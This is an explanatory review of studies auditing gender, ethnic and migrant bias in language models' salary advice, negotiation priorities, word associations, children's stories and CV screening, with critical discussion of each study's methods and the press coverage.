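Significant differences were much more common among types of migrant than between men and women. The paper's charts mark a significant gap between men and women in 12 of 40 cases, where a case is one job in one model, and a significant difference among the three kinds of migrant in 37 of 40. Senior medicine was the only job with a gender gap in all four models, and engineering had none. When the team repeated the experiment at a lower temperature, the gender gap was significant in eight cases, only four of which were among the original twelve. The differences among migrants were more robust, appearing in 28 cases. So the models treated men and women differently more often than chance would explain, generally to women's disadvantage, but the jobs affected often changed between runs.

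Expatriates tended to get the highest salary recommendations of the three kinds of migrant, and refugees mostly got the lowest, which is bias under statistical parity. The applicants were seeking the same job at the same level, and an employer would not normally pay less for it because of how a candidate came to the country. The words suggest different careers, since people tend to use "expatriate" for a professional who has moved abroad by choice. A model might assume that a refugee has less local experience or bargaining power.

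The Denver prompts name no country, so their results are not evidence about nationality. Salinas and colleagues found large differences in pay between nationalities, but their figures were estimates for whatever jobs the model had suggested. To separate the effect of nationality from that of the job, an auditor could keep the Denver job and change only the applicant's country of origin.

Sorokovikova and colleagues also combined the characteristics with the highest and lowest average salary recommendations into two profiles, a "male Asian expatriate" and a "female Hispanic refugee". The man got significantly higher recommendations in 35 of 40 cases. The team takes this as a sign that the biases add up, but the result doesn't show much about gender or ethnicity, because the kind of migrant alone made a significant difference in 37 cases. To show intersectional bias, they would need to test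 the combinations in between, such as a female Hispanic expatriate, and see whether the full combination lowers recommended pay by more than its parts do.

The share of significant comparisons is also a poor guide to the amount of money involved. The team used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the answers for two groups together and checks whether one group's answers tend to come higher. If a model gives nearly the same figure every time, even a small shift can be significant. Small differences are also easier to detect with more answers. Geiger and colleagues had over 12,000 answers for each pronoun on each side, and found significant differences in 30 of 48 comparisons between pronouns (62.5%), using a much stricter threshold. This doesn't show that their models were more than twice as biased as those in the Denver study, because they had enough data to detect gaps of around 1%.

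### Why a knowledge test showed so little

Before asking about pay, Sorokovikova and colleagues gave their models 1,800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The questions covered 18 subjects, from chemistry to marketing. The researchers told the models to answer as a woman, a White person, a refugee and so on. Of 720 comparisons between these roles, only five showed a statistically significant difference, and only two did after correcting for the number of tests.

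This difference between the tasks is unsurprising. A multiple-choice question has a correct answer, and a model that knows it will usually give it in any role. The scoring also hides small effects. If a role lowers the probability of the correct answer from 90% to 80%, the model will still nearly always choose that answer at the low temperature used for this test, so its score will barely change. A salary request has no single correct answer. When $95,000 and $100,000 are both plausible, a slight shift in their probabilities changes the average, and 30 repetitions can reveal that change.

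The two experiments also differed in whom the personal characteristics described, which was the model in the knowledge test and the user in the salary test. A model could answer chemistry questions equally well when told to answer as a woman or as a man, and still give female and male users different salary advice. A good result on the first test was therefore not strong evidence of fairness on the second.

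In another experiment, a male or female user chose an answer to one of the same questions and asked the model whether it was correct. Wherever there was a significant difference, the models accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. Sorokovikova and colleagues suspect that flawed post-training has made models more agreeable towards groups that are usually stereotyped. The same models that were more inclined to agree with women about chemistry or law also advised them to ask for lower pay than men in some jobs.

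### The $120,000 example

In July 2025, The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had advised a woman to request $280,000 and an otherwise identical man to request $400,000. These are the best-known figures associated with the Denver study, but they do not appear in it. The article's screenshots, credited to Ivan Yamshchikov, one of the study's authors, show OpenAI's o3, which was not among the models in the study. The university's press release from two weeks earlier, THWS's *Artificial Intelligence Gives Women Lower Salary Advice* (2025), does not mention the example either.

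TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report* later blurred the distinction by presenting the o3 answers alongside the study's models. It wrote that dozens of similar tests had produced the same kind of difference. It identified the job as a medical specialist in Denver, and medicine was the field where the study's gender gaps were most consistent.

The example is far from typical, even for medicine. When Claude 3.5 Haiku advised applicants for the senior job in medicine, its answers for men and women ranged from about $110,000 to $140,000. The gap in the screenshots is four times as wide as that range. The vague job title may have contributed, because a "specialist in medicine" could be a surgeon, a family doctor or an administrator, whose salaries differ greatly. If o3 based each answer on a different job, it could have produced a large gap without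 consistently favouring men.

In the Birchtree blog post *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs*, the writer tried the prompt again and reports that o3 gave the woman the higher figure, and rightly adds that a single test proves nothing. When the writer let o3 explain its answer instead of demanding only a number, the model mentioned the pay gap between male and female doctors and recommended that the woman open 5–10% above the upper end of local salaries to offset it. A user who sees this reasoning can also disagree with it. The second test is also only one conversation, but it suggests that asking for only a number, as both large studies did, may affect what they measured.

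The $120,000 gap therefore describes only one pair of answers. The Next Web also overstated the findings when it said that models "consistently" advise women to ask for less, since the gender gap was significant in 12 of the study's 40 cases.

### Names and earlier conversations

Two other teams relied on implicit cues. Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 make hiring decisions and recommend salaries. They used 320 first names that strongly suggest a gender and race, 40 occupations and more than 750,000 prompts. Recommended salaries for candidates with identical qualifications differed by up to 5% between combinations of race and gender, or $4,000 a year on a salary of $80,000. This is the largest difference between any two groups, so the typical gap between men and women may be smaller.

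In the hiring decisions, the models preferred candidates with White female-sounding names to every other group, so women were not at a general disadvantage. Nghiem and colleagues also found that the results matched US labour data only inconsistently, which makes it unlikely that the models were simply reproducing existing differences in the workforce.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, came closer to everyday use by testing models without directly telling them anything about the user. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, from a collection that records each person's gender, ethnicity, age and region of birth. They then added each of 100 salary questions to the end of each conversation, as if the same user had changed the subject. Each question gave a job title, a type of company, a city, a degree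 and previous experience, and asked for a single number. They put the resulting prompts, about 800,000 per model, to Llama 3 and Qwen3.

Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. Geiger and colleagues found the opposite on the employee's side, as did a 2026 negotiation study from Harvard and MIT, in which all four models advised men to ask for more. Llama 3 and Qwen3 recommended lower salaries to users who were not White. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so this difference may reflect origin as much as race. The gaps were statistically significant but tiny, with the largest average difference just over $400.

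Kearney and colleagues interpret the gaps as responses to markers of identity in people's writing. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the conversations differed in content as well as style. Many were about personal values or controversial subjects, and some users may have stated their gender or origin outright. The team adjusted for conversation type and some other user characteristics, but didn't compare conversations that were identical except for the user's gender, as a counterfactual audit would.

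Sorokovikova and colleagues argue that a chatbot with a memory can give biased advice even when users don't mention their gender and background again, because it already knows them from earlier conversations. Kearney and colleagues found that earlier conversations did influence the recommendations, but by far less than the headlines about pay would suggest. However, their conversations averaged only 3.4 turns, and a chatbot that has accumulated months of personal details might be influenced more.

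### Equal salaries for invented workers

Models show yet another pattern when they describe workers instead of advising them. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, four models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium) each wrote profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, over 1.5 million profiles in all. The prompt gave only the occupation, and the model made up a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and short biography.

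The salaries depended on the occupation. The models ranked occupations by pay in a fairly similar order to official statistics (a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.80), although they gave chief executives and other prestigious workers far too much. Within an occupation, gender made almost no difference. Across the occupations compared, the median gap between men and women was $7,592 in favour of men in official data, but zero in three of the four models and $750 in Gemini. For the software developers mentioned earlier, for example, three models gave men and women identical salaries.

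The comparison covers only 11 to 24 occupations per model because the official statistics leave out pay for small groups of workers and the models often generated only men or only women for an occupation. Even if a model assigns men and women equal pay within each occupation, women can still have lower average pay overall. This would happen, for example, if the model made all the nurses women and all the electricians men, and assigned electricians higher pay.

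A model that gives these equal salaries can still give unequal advice, most obviously because estimating pay and advising on an opening salary request are different tasks. Published pay figures for an occupation are easy to find, and a model can use the same one for every profile. Advice on an opening request also depends on judgements about confidence, risk and how the employer may react, which leaves more room for stereotypes about men and women.

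Gender also enters the two tasks in different ways. In the profiles, the model chooses the gender itself, and the prompt doesn't draw attention to it. In the Denver study, the prompt gave few facts besides gender, which the user had apparently thought worth mentioning. Kearney and colleagues included a degree, experience and a type of company in their questions, and found very small gaps. This fits the pattern in job suggestions, where nationality seemed to matter most when the prompt contained little else. The cues also differed between the studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

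The contrast may also be partly due to the choice of average. The profile audit reports medians, so it could miss a small gap in the profiles. GPT-4 Turbo's advice to men and women about the job at Google, for example, had equal medians but different means.

Whether the equal salaries are fair depends on their use. They satisfy statistical parity but understate the real pay gap, so a researcher who used the profiles to study the workforce would get a false picture of what women earn. A woman deciding what salary to ask for, however, might do better with the equal figure than with an accurate one.

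## Do models steer women towards caregiving and men towards earning?

Models steer women towards caregiving and men towards earning when they give advice on negotiating a job. The best evidence is an October 2026 study in which four models ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although the candidates were otherwise identical. Models show a similar pattern in other tests, where they divide words about home and work between a man and a woman. The pattern is weaker in recent children's stories, where it mostly appears as warmer language for girls.

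### Two experiments on negotiation advice

Job candidates can negotiate more than salary, including hours, leave, company shares and which clients they work with. Unequal salaries are fairly easy to spot, especially where employers publish pay ranges. Inequality in other terms is harder to spot, because they vary from person to person and few people know what a colleague asked for. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) therefore looked at what models advise men and women to negotiate, as well as how much pay to seek.

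They based the prompts for their first, exploratory experiment on how professionals had used an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two US universities. The candidate stated their gender, was 35 or 45 years old, and worked as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. The prompts gave little other information, so the model had a lot of freedom in its answers. The 6,000 answers contained 139,151 suggestions of things to negotiate, about 23 per answer. The team sorted these suggestions into a list of employment terms.

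For the second experiment, the team registered its predictions in advance and sent 80,000 queries, 20,000 each to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This time only a first name and matching pronouns indicated gender. All the names were stereotypically White, so that differences in perceived race would not affect the comparison. The models recommended a target salary and a salary range, and ranked 25 employment terms from the first experiment by priority. No prompt in either experiment mentioned children, family circumstances or what the candidate wanted from the job.

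The models recommended higher salaries to men in both experiments. In the first, the gap averaged $2,408 and favoured men for every combination of age and occupation. In the second, it averaged $5,820 over the four models, but ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Born and colleagues rightly prefer not to emphasise this average. Each model received the same number of queries, so Claude's gap accounts for about two-thirds of it, and the other three gaps must average only about $2,500. That is still more than the roughly $1,000 that Geiger and colleagues found in 2024.

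All four models also gave men a wider range to negotiate within, by $2,961 on average. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. Born and colleagues interpret the wider range as giving men more flexibility. Some of the difference may arise because the models set the range as a percentage of the target, so a higher target produces a wider range.

### Which terms to ask for

In the ranking task, the models gave ten of the 25 terms significantly higher priority for women and 14 for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. The table gives the largest differences as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the term higher for women, and below 1, higher for men.

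| Employment term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

If a model puts a term among its top five for 30% of men, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it does so for about 50% of women, and a ratio of 0.61 means about 21%. Most of the 25 differences were smaller than these. With 80,000 queries, even slight differences are statistically significant, and Born and colleagues call many of the 25 modest.

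If a model ranks remote work and parental leave higher for women, it must rank other terms lower for them, even if it doesn't particularly associate those terms with men. That may be why something as neutral as technology and equipment ranked higher for men.

The open questions in the first experiment didn't have this limitation, and the answers showed a similar pattern. Standard terms such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for both genders. But advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave. Advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of the mentions of stock options or equity. These percentages are shares of each term's total mentions, so they don't show how often advice to women brought up childcare.

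### Caregivers and breadwinners

Born and colleagues checked whether their own assumptions had led them to call remote work a caregiver's priority and relocation a breadwinner's. They had 500 US adults rate all 25 terms on a scale from −10 (strongly associated with the traditional breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with the traditional caregiver). They then compared these ratings with how much more important the models had made each term for men than for women.

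The more people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to prioritise it for men relative to women. The rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items, was −0.71. It would be 1 if the orders were identical, −1 if one were the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they were unrelated. The relationship was strong but had exceptions, and because there were only 25 terms, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.86 to −0.45. The correlation depends only on the order of the terms, so it would be the same if every gap between men and women were a tenth of the size.

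The differences follow a widely shared idea of who earns and who cares for the family. All four models showed this pattern, so it is unlikely to result from something peculiar to one company's training.

### Is it just good personal advice?

Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about their own preferences is statistical discrimination, even when the average is accurate. They therefore reject the defence that women may, on average, care more about flexibility and men more about pay, so the models might only be predicting what each candidate is likely to want, as a good adviser would. They add that workplaces and expectations about childcare shape these preferences, and cite research suggesting that the gender difference shrinks when people see how much long-term pay they give up for family-friendly terms.

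The first of these replies is a little too broad, since all advice to strangers relies on averages. Few people would object if a model brought up pensions sooner with a 60-year-old than with a 25-year-old. But a model can ask candidates whether they want parental leave or shares, or give everyone the same list, instead of guessing. A wrong guess could also cost the candidate money, because shares, important clients and a willingness to move often lead to higher pay and promotion later.

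The defence that the models reflect average preferences also requires their differences between women and men to be about as large as the real ones, and Born and colleagues did not compare the two. The 500 ratings don't show whether this is so, because they measure ideas about family roles, which would match the models' rankings whether the models' differences were accurate or exaggerated. Preferences are an even weaker explanation for the salary gap, because a woman who wants to work from home two days a week doesn't necessarily want less money.

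Born and colleagues did not measure whether users follow the advice. A woman who reads a long list of suggestions may ignore the ones about childcare and ask for shares. Earlier research has found that people's expectations before a negotiation influence the outcome, so the advice could plausibly affect what users obtain, but the size of any effect is unknown. The jobs and raters were American, and there may be much less parental leave to negotiate where the law already guarantees a generous amount.

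*Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) used questions from real users and found no large, systematic gender difference in how much information the answers contained. This is compatible with what Born and colleagues found, because an answer about childcare can be just as informative as one about shares. An audit that measures only the amount or quality of advice would miss the kind of steering they found.

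### Julia, Ben and the wedding workshop

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested the link between women and home more directly. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair groups with ideas. The model receives a shuffled list of words, such as "office", "salary", "wedding" and "children", and has to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is:

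(share of home words given to Julia) + (share of career words given to Ben) − 1

If the model gives Julia five of the seven home words and Ben six of the seven career words, the score is 5/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.57. A completely stereotypical answer scores 1 and its exact opposite scores −1. A model that writes "Ben" after every word scores 0, so a general preference for one name does not count as a stereotype. This matters because models can strongly favour whichever name comes first. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* by Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), small models were 2.5 to 22 times more likely to choose the first of two names than the second.

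Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found a moderate tendency to pair women with home and men with careers. They also asked the models to suggest how Julia and Ben, a young married couple, should divide the leadership of two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. GPT-4 was more likely to assign the wedding workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben, and all but one of the other models showed a similar bias. However, GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people.

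One explanation is that the statement is obviously offensive, while either way of assigning the workshops is harmless in a single case, so the bias appears only over many couples. The workshop question also makes the model compare a man with a woman. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one person at a time instead, its answers were less biased. It agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, and 100% of the time that she should study humanities. Similarly, in the Turin recruitment experiments, GPT-5 showed strong gender preferences only when it had to choose between a man and a woman.

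The negotiation study is stronger evidence in this respect because each query concerned a single candidate. The models never had to compare a man with a woman, but their advice still differed. Bai and colleagues also warn that their decision tasks closely resemble their word tests, which limits how far the results apply to more realistic uses.

### What happens when the model reasons first?

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps, usually called reasoning, before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the same word test 50 times with and without reasoning. The table shows the average scores for home and career words.

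| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.989 | 0.225 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.995 | 0.028 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.813 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.508 | 0.465 |

Without reasoning, the GPT and Claude models divided the words almost perfectly along stereotypical lines, so this association had not disappeared by 2025. With reasoning, Claude's score fell nearly to zero. The change for OpenAI is harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. The small changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant, but the test of Llama was hardly fair because its prompt included instructions both to think step by step and to add no other text to its answer, which left it little room to reason.

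Reasoning did not reduce associations in general. When Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words unrelated to social groups, the scores did not change significantly. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring out values the models learned in post-training. On a related test with words about power, such as "dominant" and "submissive", Claude's score went from 0.703 to −0.247, which leans against the stereotype.

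Reasoning would probably not have the same effect on career advice. A list that mixes "wedding" and "salary" with the names Julia and Ben looks very much like a test of gender stereotypes, unlike a request for help from one candidate. Repeating the ranking of employment terms with reasoning switched on and off would test this.

### Family roles in children's stories

UNESCO found a much cruder version of the same division in 2024. Its report, which the UK National Commission for UNESCO calls *Challenging systematic prejudices*, covered GPT-2, ChatGPT and Llama 2. According to Workplace Insight (2024), Llama 2 gave women domestic roles four times as often as men. Its stories about boys and men often used words like "treasure", "woods" and "sea", while those about women often used "garden", "love" and "husband". These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical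 interest.

Some of the same settings appeared in a later study. In *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three small open models write roughly 350,000 bedtime stories in eight languages. In each prompt, a parent described the family's nationality, religion and social class and asked for a story for a six-year-old girl, boy or child. Another model then extracted the settings and the words describing the main character. With Qwen3 8B, "forest" and "river" were more typical of stories for boys, and "kitchen" and "garden" of stories for girls.

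The two larger models used more words about caring and community in girls' stories than in boys' in every language. Other differences depended on the language. Qwen3 linked boys with intelligence most clearly in Arabic and Russian, and Llama 3.1 8B linked them with initiative and independence most clearly in Japanese and Spanish. Llama's descriptions of boys and girls also differed more in languages with grammatical gender, but Qwen3's did not, so grammar alone doesn't fully explain the differences. The Swahili results are the least reliable because only 31% of Llama 3.1's stories and 58% of Qwen3's passed the check that they were in Swahili.

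The third model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed almost no gender difference. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary and generic plots, not to better training. Bai and colleagues also found weaker associations in smaller models, as did *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* in a medical version of the word test. A model can therefore have a low bias score simply because it isn't capable of much variety.

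Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, covered more models but only English. They analysed 62,873 short bedtime stories from 16 models, including versions of GPT and Claude, and counted words from standard psychological lists. Stories for sons contained 8.5% more words about agency (acting and achieving) and 6.7% fewer about communion (warmth and relationships) than stories for daughters. Words suggesting sociability were 14.4% less common in stories for sons, and this difference was larger when the storyteller was male.

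Each prompt also named one of 35 countries as the family's origin. In the combined results for each country, sons got more agency words and daughters more communion words, but the size of the difference varied. For agency, it was close to zero for the Philippines and about 16% for Iran.

These differences are easy to overstate. Stories for sons had roughly one extra agency word for every two or three stories. Words about family were only 3.7% less common for sons, and career words were so rare (320 in the whole collection) that their apparent doubling in stories for sons means little. When three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories, their judgements of warmth agreed fairly well with the word counts (rank correlation 0.67), but the correlation for agency was only 0.25 and could have been due to chance. The counts are therefore reasonable evidence that models write more warmly for daughters,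 much weaker evidence that sons get more active heroes, and almost no evidence about who earns the money.

### Mothers, fathers and housework

The association between women and childcare can also put men at a disadvantage. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) tested how models would divide parenting time in a scenario based on Czech family law. One parent had a risk factor, such as clinical depression or a history of partner violence, and the parents were either called Adam and Eve or had neutral labels. Averaged over all the models, Eve received more time than Adam with every risk factor except intravenous drug use. However, one model gave Adam more time than Eve in cases of alcohol abuse, irresponsible spending and child abuse. The study is explicitly preliminary and covers a single scenario, but bias would matter more here than in a bedtime story if a parent or lawyer relied on the answer.

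Some evidence on housework comes from image generators. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that they mostly showed women cleaning and men taking out the rubbish. Real couples tend to share some of the chores that the generators gave to women, such as making the bed.

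## Do models favour men or women when they screen CVs?

Most models released since 2024 slightly favour women when they screen CVs, even though their job suggestions and negotiation advice contain gender stereotypes. The gap is usually small when a model judges one applicant at a time. It grows when the model has to choose between a man and a woman, although the order of the two candidates then often matters more than their gender. Exceptions that favour men include some small open models and one model from 2023.

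### Scoring one CV at a time

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on about 361,000 fictitious CVs for 20 entry-level jobs. The researchers drew the work experience, education and skills at random from real-world data, gave each CV a name that suggested a gender and race, and had the model score it from 0 to 100. With so many random CVs, the men and women were equally qualified on average, so any difference in their average scores must come from the names.

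Women scored 0.45 points higher than men overall, but the gap was 0.22 points among White applicants and about 0.68 among Black applicants. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher and Black men 0.30 lower. This bias is intersectional, and an audit that compared only women with men would have missed the penalty for Black men.

GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so a gap of 0.45 is equivalent to about one in eleven women's CVs scoring five points higher. This difference matters most near a cut-off. If an employer accepts everyone who scores 80 or more, about 35% of applicants pass. Compared with similar White men, the chance of passing is 1.4 percentage points higher for White women, 1.7 points higher for Black women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. Women had the advantage in both male- and female-dominated jobs. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender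 and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the team's summary of a later version of the study, reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B also scored women higher.

In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) took 300 real CVs from health care, finance and construction, removed the names and made three versions of each: one with the line "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female" and one with neither. Ten models scored every version from 0 to 10. The team then ranked the three versions of each CV by score, with ties sharing a rank.

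All ten models ranked women higher on average, and in seven the difference was statistically significant in at least one industry. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, it was significant in all three industries. Five models disadvantaged men more in health care than in the other two industries. The ranks show how consistent the preference was but not how large, because a lead of one point produces the same ranking as a lead of five.

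Wang and colleagues also tested whether statistical discrimination could explain the gap. In statistical discrimination, an employer uses gender to guess what a CV leaves out. Economists distinguish this from taste-based discrimination, in which the employer prefers one gender however much the CV reveals. If the gap came from statistical discrimination, it should change as the CV gets longer. The team cut the CVs to roughly 10%, 40% and 60% of their content and found no significant change in eight of the ten models.

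They conclude that the bias in these models is taste-based. That is a little too confident, because their significance threshold was so strict (p < 0.0005) that the test could have missed a moderate trend. Still, the result gives employers little reason to expect more detailed CVs to remove the gap.

The published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates when assessing Texas teaching applications.

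### Passing or rejecting an applicant

Gao and colleagues asked each model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether an applicant for an entry-level US job should get a phone interview. The models answered "yes" or "no" instead of giving a score. The table shows nine of the 13 models tested for gender bias.

| Model | Released | Applicants passed | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 1.92 for men |
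| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 57% | 1.85 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 35% | 0.84 for women |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 51% | 0.53 for women |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 46% | 2.12 for women |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 49% | 0.63 for women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 81% | 0.11 for men (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 0.67 for women |

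GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, and the other two, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no significant gap. The smallest gap in favour of women, 0.18 points for Gemma 4, did not meet the team's stricter threshold.

The same percentage-point gap between men and women has a larger effect on the impact ratio when a model passes fewer people. Claude 3 Haiku passed roughly 22% of the men and 28% of the women, an impact ratio of about 79%, just below the 80% warning level. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed about 92% of the men and 90% of the women, a ratio of 98%.

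Names can affect individual decisions even when the overall gap between men and women is zero. GPT-5.4 mini gave the man and the woman different answers in 3,422 of 48,048 pairs (7%), favouring the man in 1,738 and the woman in 1,684. Some of these applicants apparently gained or lost an interview because of their name, though the model didn't consistently favour either gender.

### Choosing between two CVs

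In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. He ran each pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so that the quality of the CVs could not favour either gender. The test covered 70 occupations and produced 30,690 usable decisions. Some of the 22 models had also written the CVs and job descriptions.

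The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 favoured women by a statistically significant margin. They also chose women more often in every occupation, although the difference for carpenters was not significant. When Rozado added a line stating each candidate's gender, the woman's share rose to 58.9%. When he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the man, the preference disappeared, which confirms that the models were responding to the names.

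The order of the candidates had a larger effect than their gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured whoever came first. Combined with the overall rate at which the models chose women, this implies that a woman listed first won about 70% of the time and a man listed first about 57%, so a man listed first was still more likely to be chosen than the woman listed after him.

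Rozado also had the models score the same CVs separately from 1 to 10. Women scored higher overall, but the difference was negligible (Cohen's d = 0.09) and not significant for any individual model. A likely reason is that a coarse scale allows ties. If a model gives both candidates an 8, a slight leaning towards one doesn't affect the scores, but it can decide a forced choice.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) tested 20 models on other decisions about pairs of people. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time for something desirable, such as a promotion or a mortgage. For something undesirable, such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose the man slightly more often (51.3%). The models therefore weren't just picking women's names regardless of the question, since they would then have chosen women more often for layoffs too.

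In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) found that models choosing between two CVs of similar quality, across four professions, tended to pick the first if both were strong and the second if both were weaker. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini chose women 54.8% of the time. When the candidates were a man and a woman, it chose the one in the favoured position 92.8% of the time, almost as often as when both had the same gender (93.6%).

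Such a strong position effect can hide a gender preference. A model that always picks the first CV will choose exactly 50% women if the auditor tries both orders, even if it would otherwise lean towards women. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the question many times at a higher temperature, so that the weaker preference may appear. They also found preferences between particular names of the same gender. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons. An auditor who uses only a few names could mistake such a preference for gender bias.

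### Six small models and 332,044 job advertisements

The main evidence that models favour men comes from *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025). The researchers took 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal and asked six open models which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview. The models had no CVs, only the advertisement and the two titles. The researchers then reversed the order of the titles.

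| Model | Women chosen, original order | Women chosen, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% |

The paper's abstract states that most of the models tend to favour men, but with the titles in their original order, three favoured men and three favoured women. Ministral's apparent bias against women, the most extreme of the six, depended almost entirely on the order of the titles. Averaged over both orders, three models favoured women, two favoured men, and Ministral chose each about half the time. Qwen's preference for men was still large and stable, and the papers on newer models give no reason to dismiss it.

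The abstract also states that the models favoured men especially for better-paid jobs. In their original choices, three models recommended women for lower-paid jobs than men, two for better-paid jobs and one for jobs with about the same pay. To compare the models more fairly, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi set a separate cut-off for the probability each model gave to "Ms.", so that each chose women for half of the advertisements. Five of the six models then recommended women for jobs that paid less than those for men, by about 9% for Granite and Llama 3.1, 13% for Qwen, 48% for Gemma and 57% for Ministral. Llama 3 recommended women for jobs that paid about 16% more. Only 36% of the advertisements gave a salary.

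These pay gaps arise largely because the models sort men and women into different occupations. A standard measure of this is the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |w − m|

w is the share of women's recommendations that fall in one occupation, m is the same share for men, and the sum runs over all occupations. The index is 0 if men and women have the same mix of occupations and 1 if they never share one. After the adjustment, the index ranged from 0.21 for Granite and Qwen to 0.38 for Gemma. For Llama 3.1, a small pay gap in the original choices disappeared when the researchers compared similar jobs within the same occupation and state.

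Llama 3.1 chose women for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of jobs in personal care. It leaned towards women when an advertisement mentioned remote work or flexible schedules and towards men when it mentioned travel or night shifts. Born and colleagues found a similar pattern in negotiation advice. About 2% of the advertisements explicitly asked for a man or a woman, and Llama 3.1 chose a man for 87% of those that asked for men and a woman for 90% of those that asked for women. Its overall preference also changed with the personality the researchers told it to adopt. It chose women 11% of the time with a disagreeable personality and 95% of the time with one very open to new experiences.

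### Why do the studies disagree?

Gao and colleagues attribute the change of direction to differences between older and newer models. Their evidence is better than a comparison between studies because they gave every model the same applicants and instructions, but only one of their models dates from 2023. Other researchers also tested GPT-3.5 and got different results. In *Computer says 'no'*, Lippens (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate applicants for jobs in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

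| Audit of GPT-3.5 | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Pass or reject one applicant | Men favoured by 1.92 percentage points |
| An and colleagues | Score one CV from 0 to 100 | Women favoured by 0.45 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Score one CV from 0 to 10, gender stated | Women favoured in all three industries |
| Lippens | Score one CV from 1 to 100, in Dutch | No significant gender gap |

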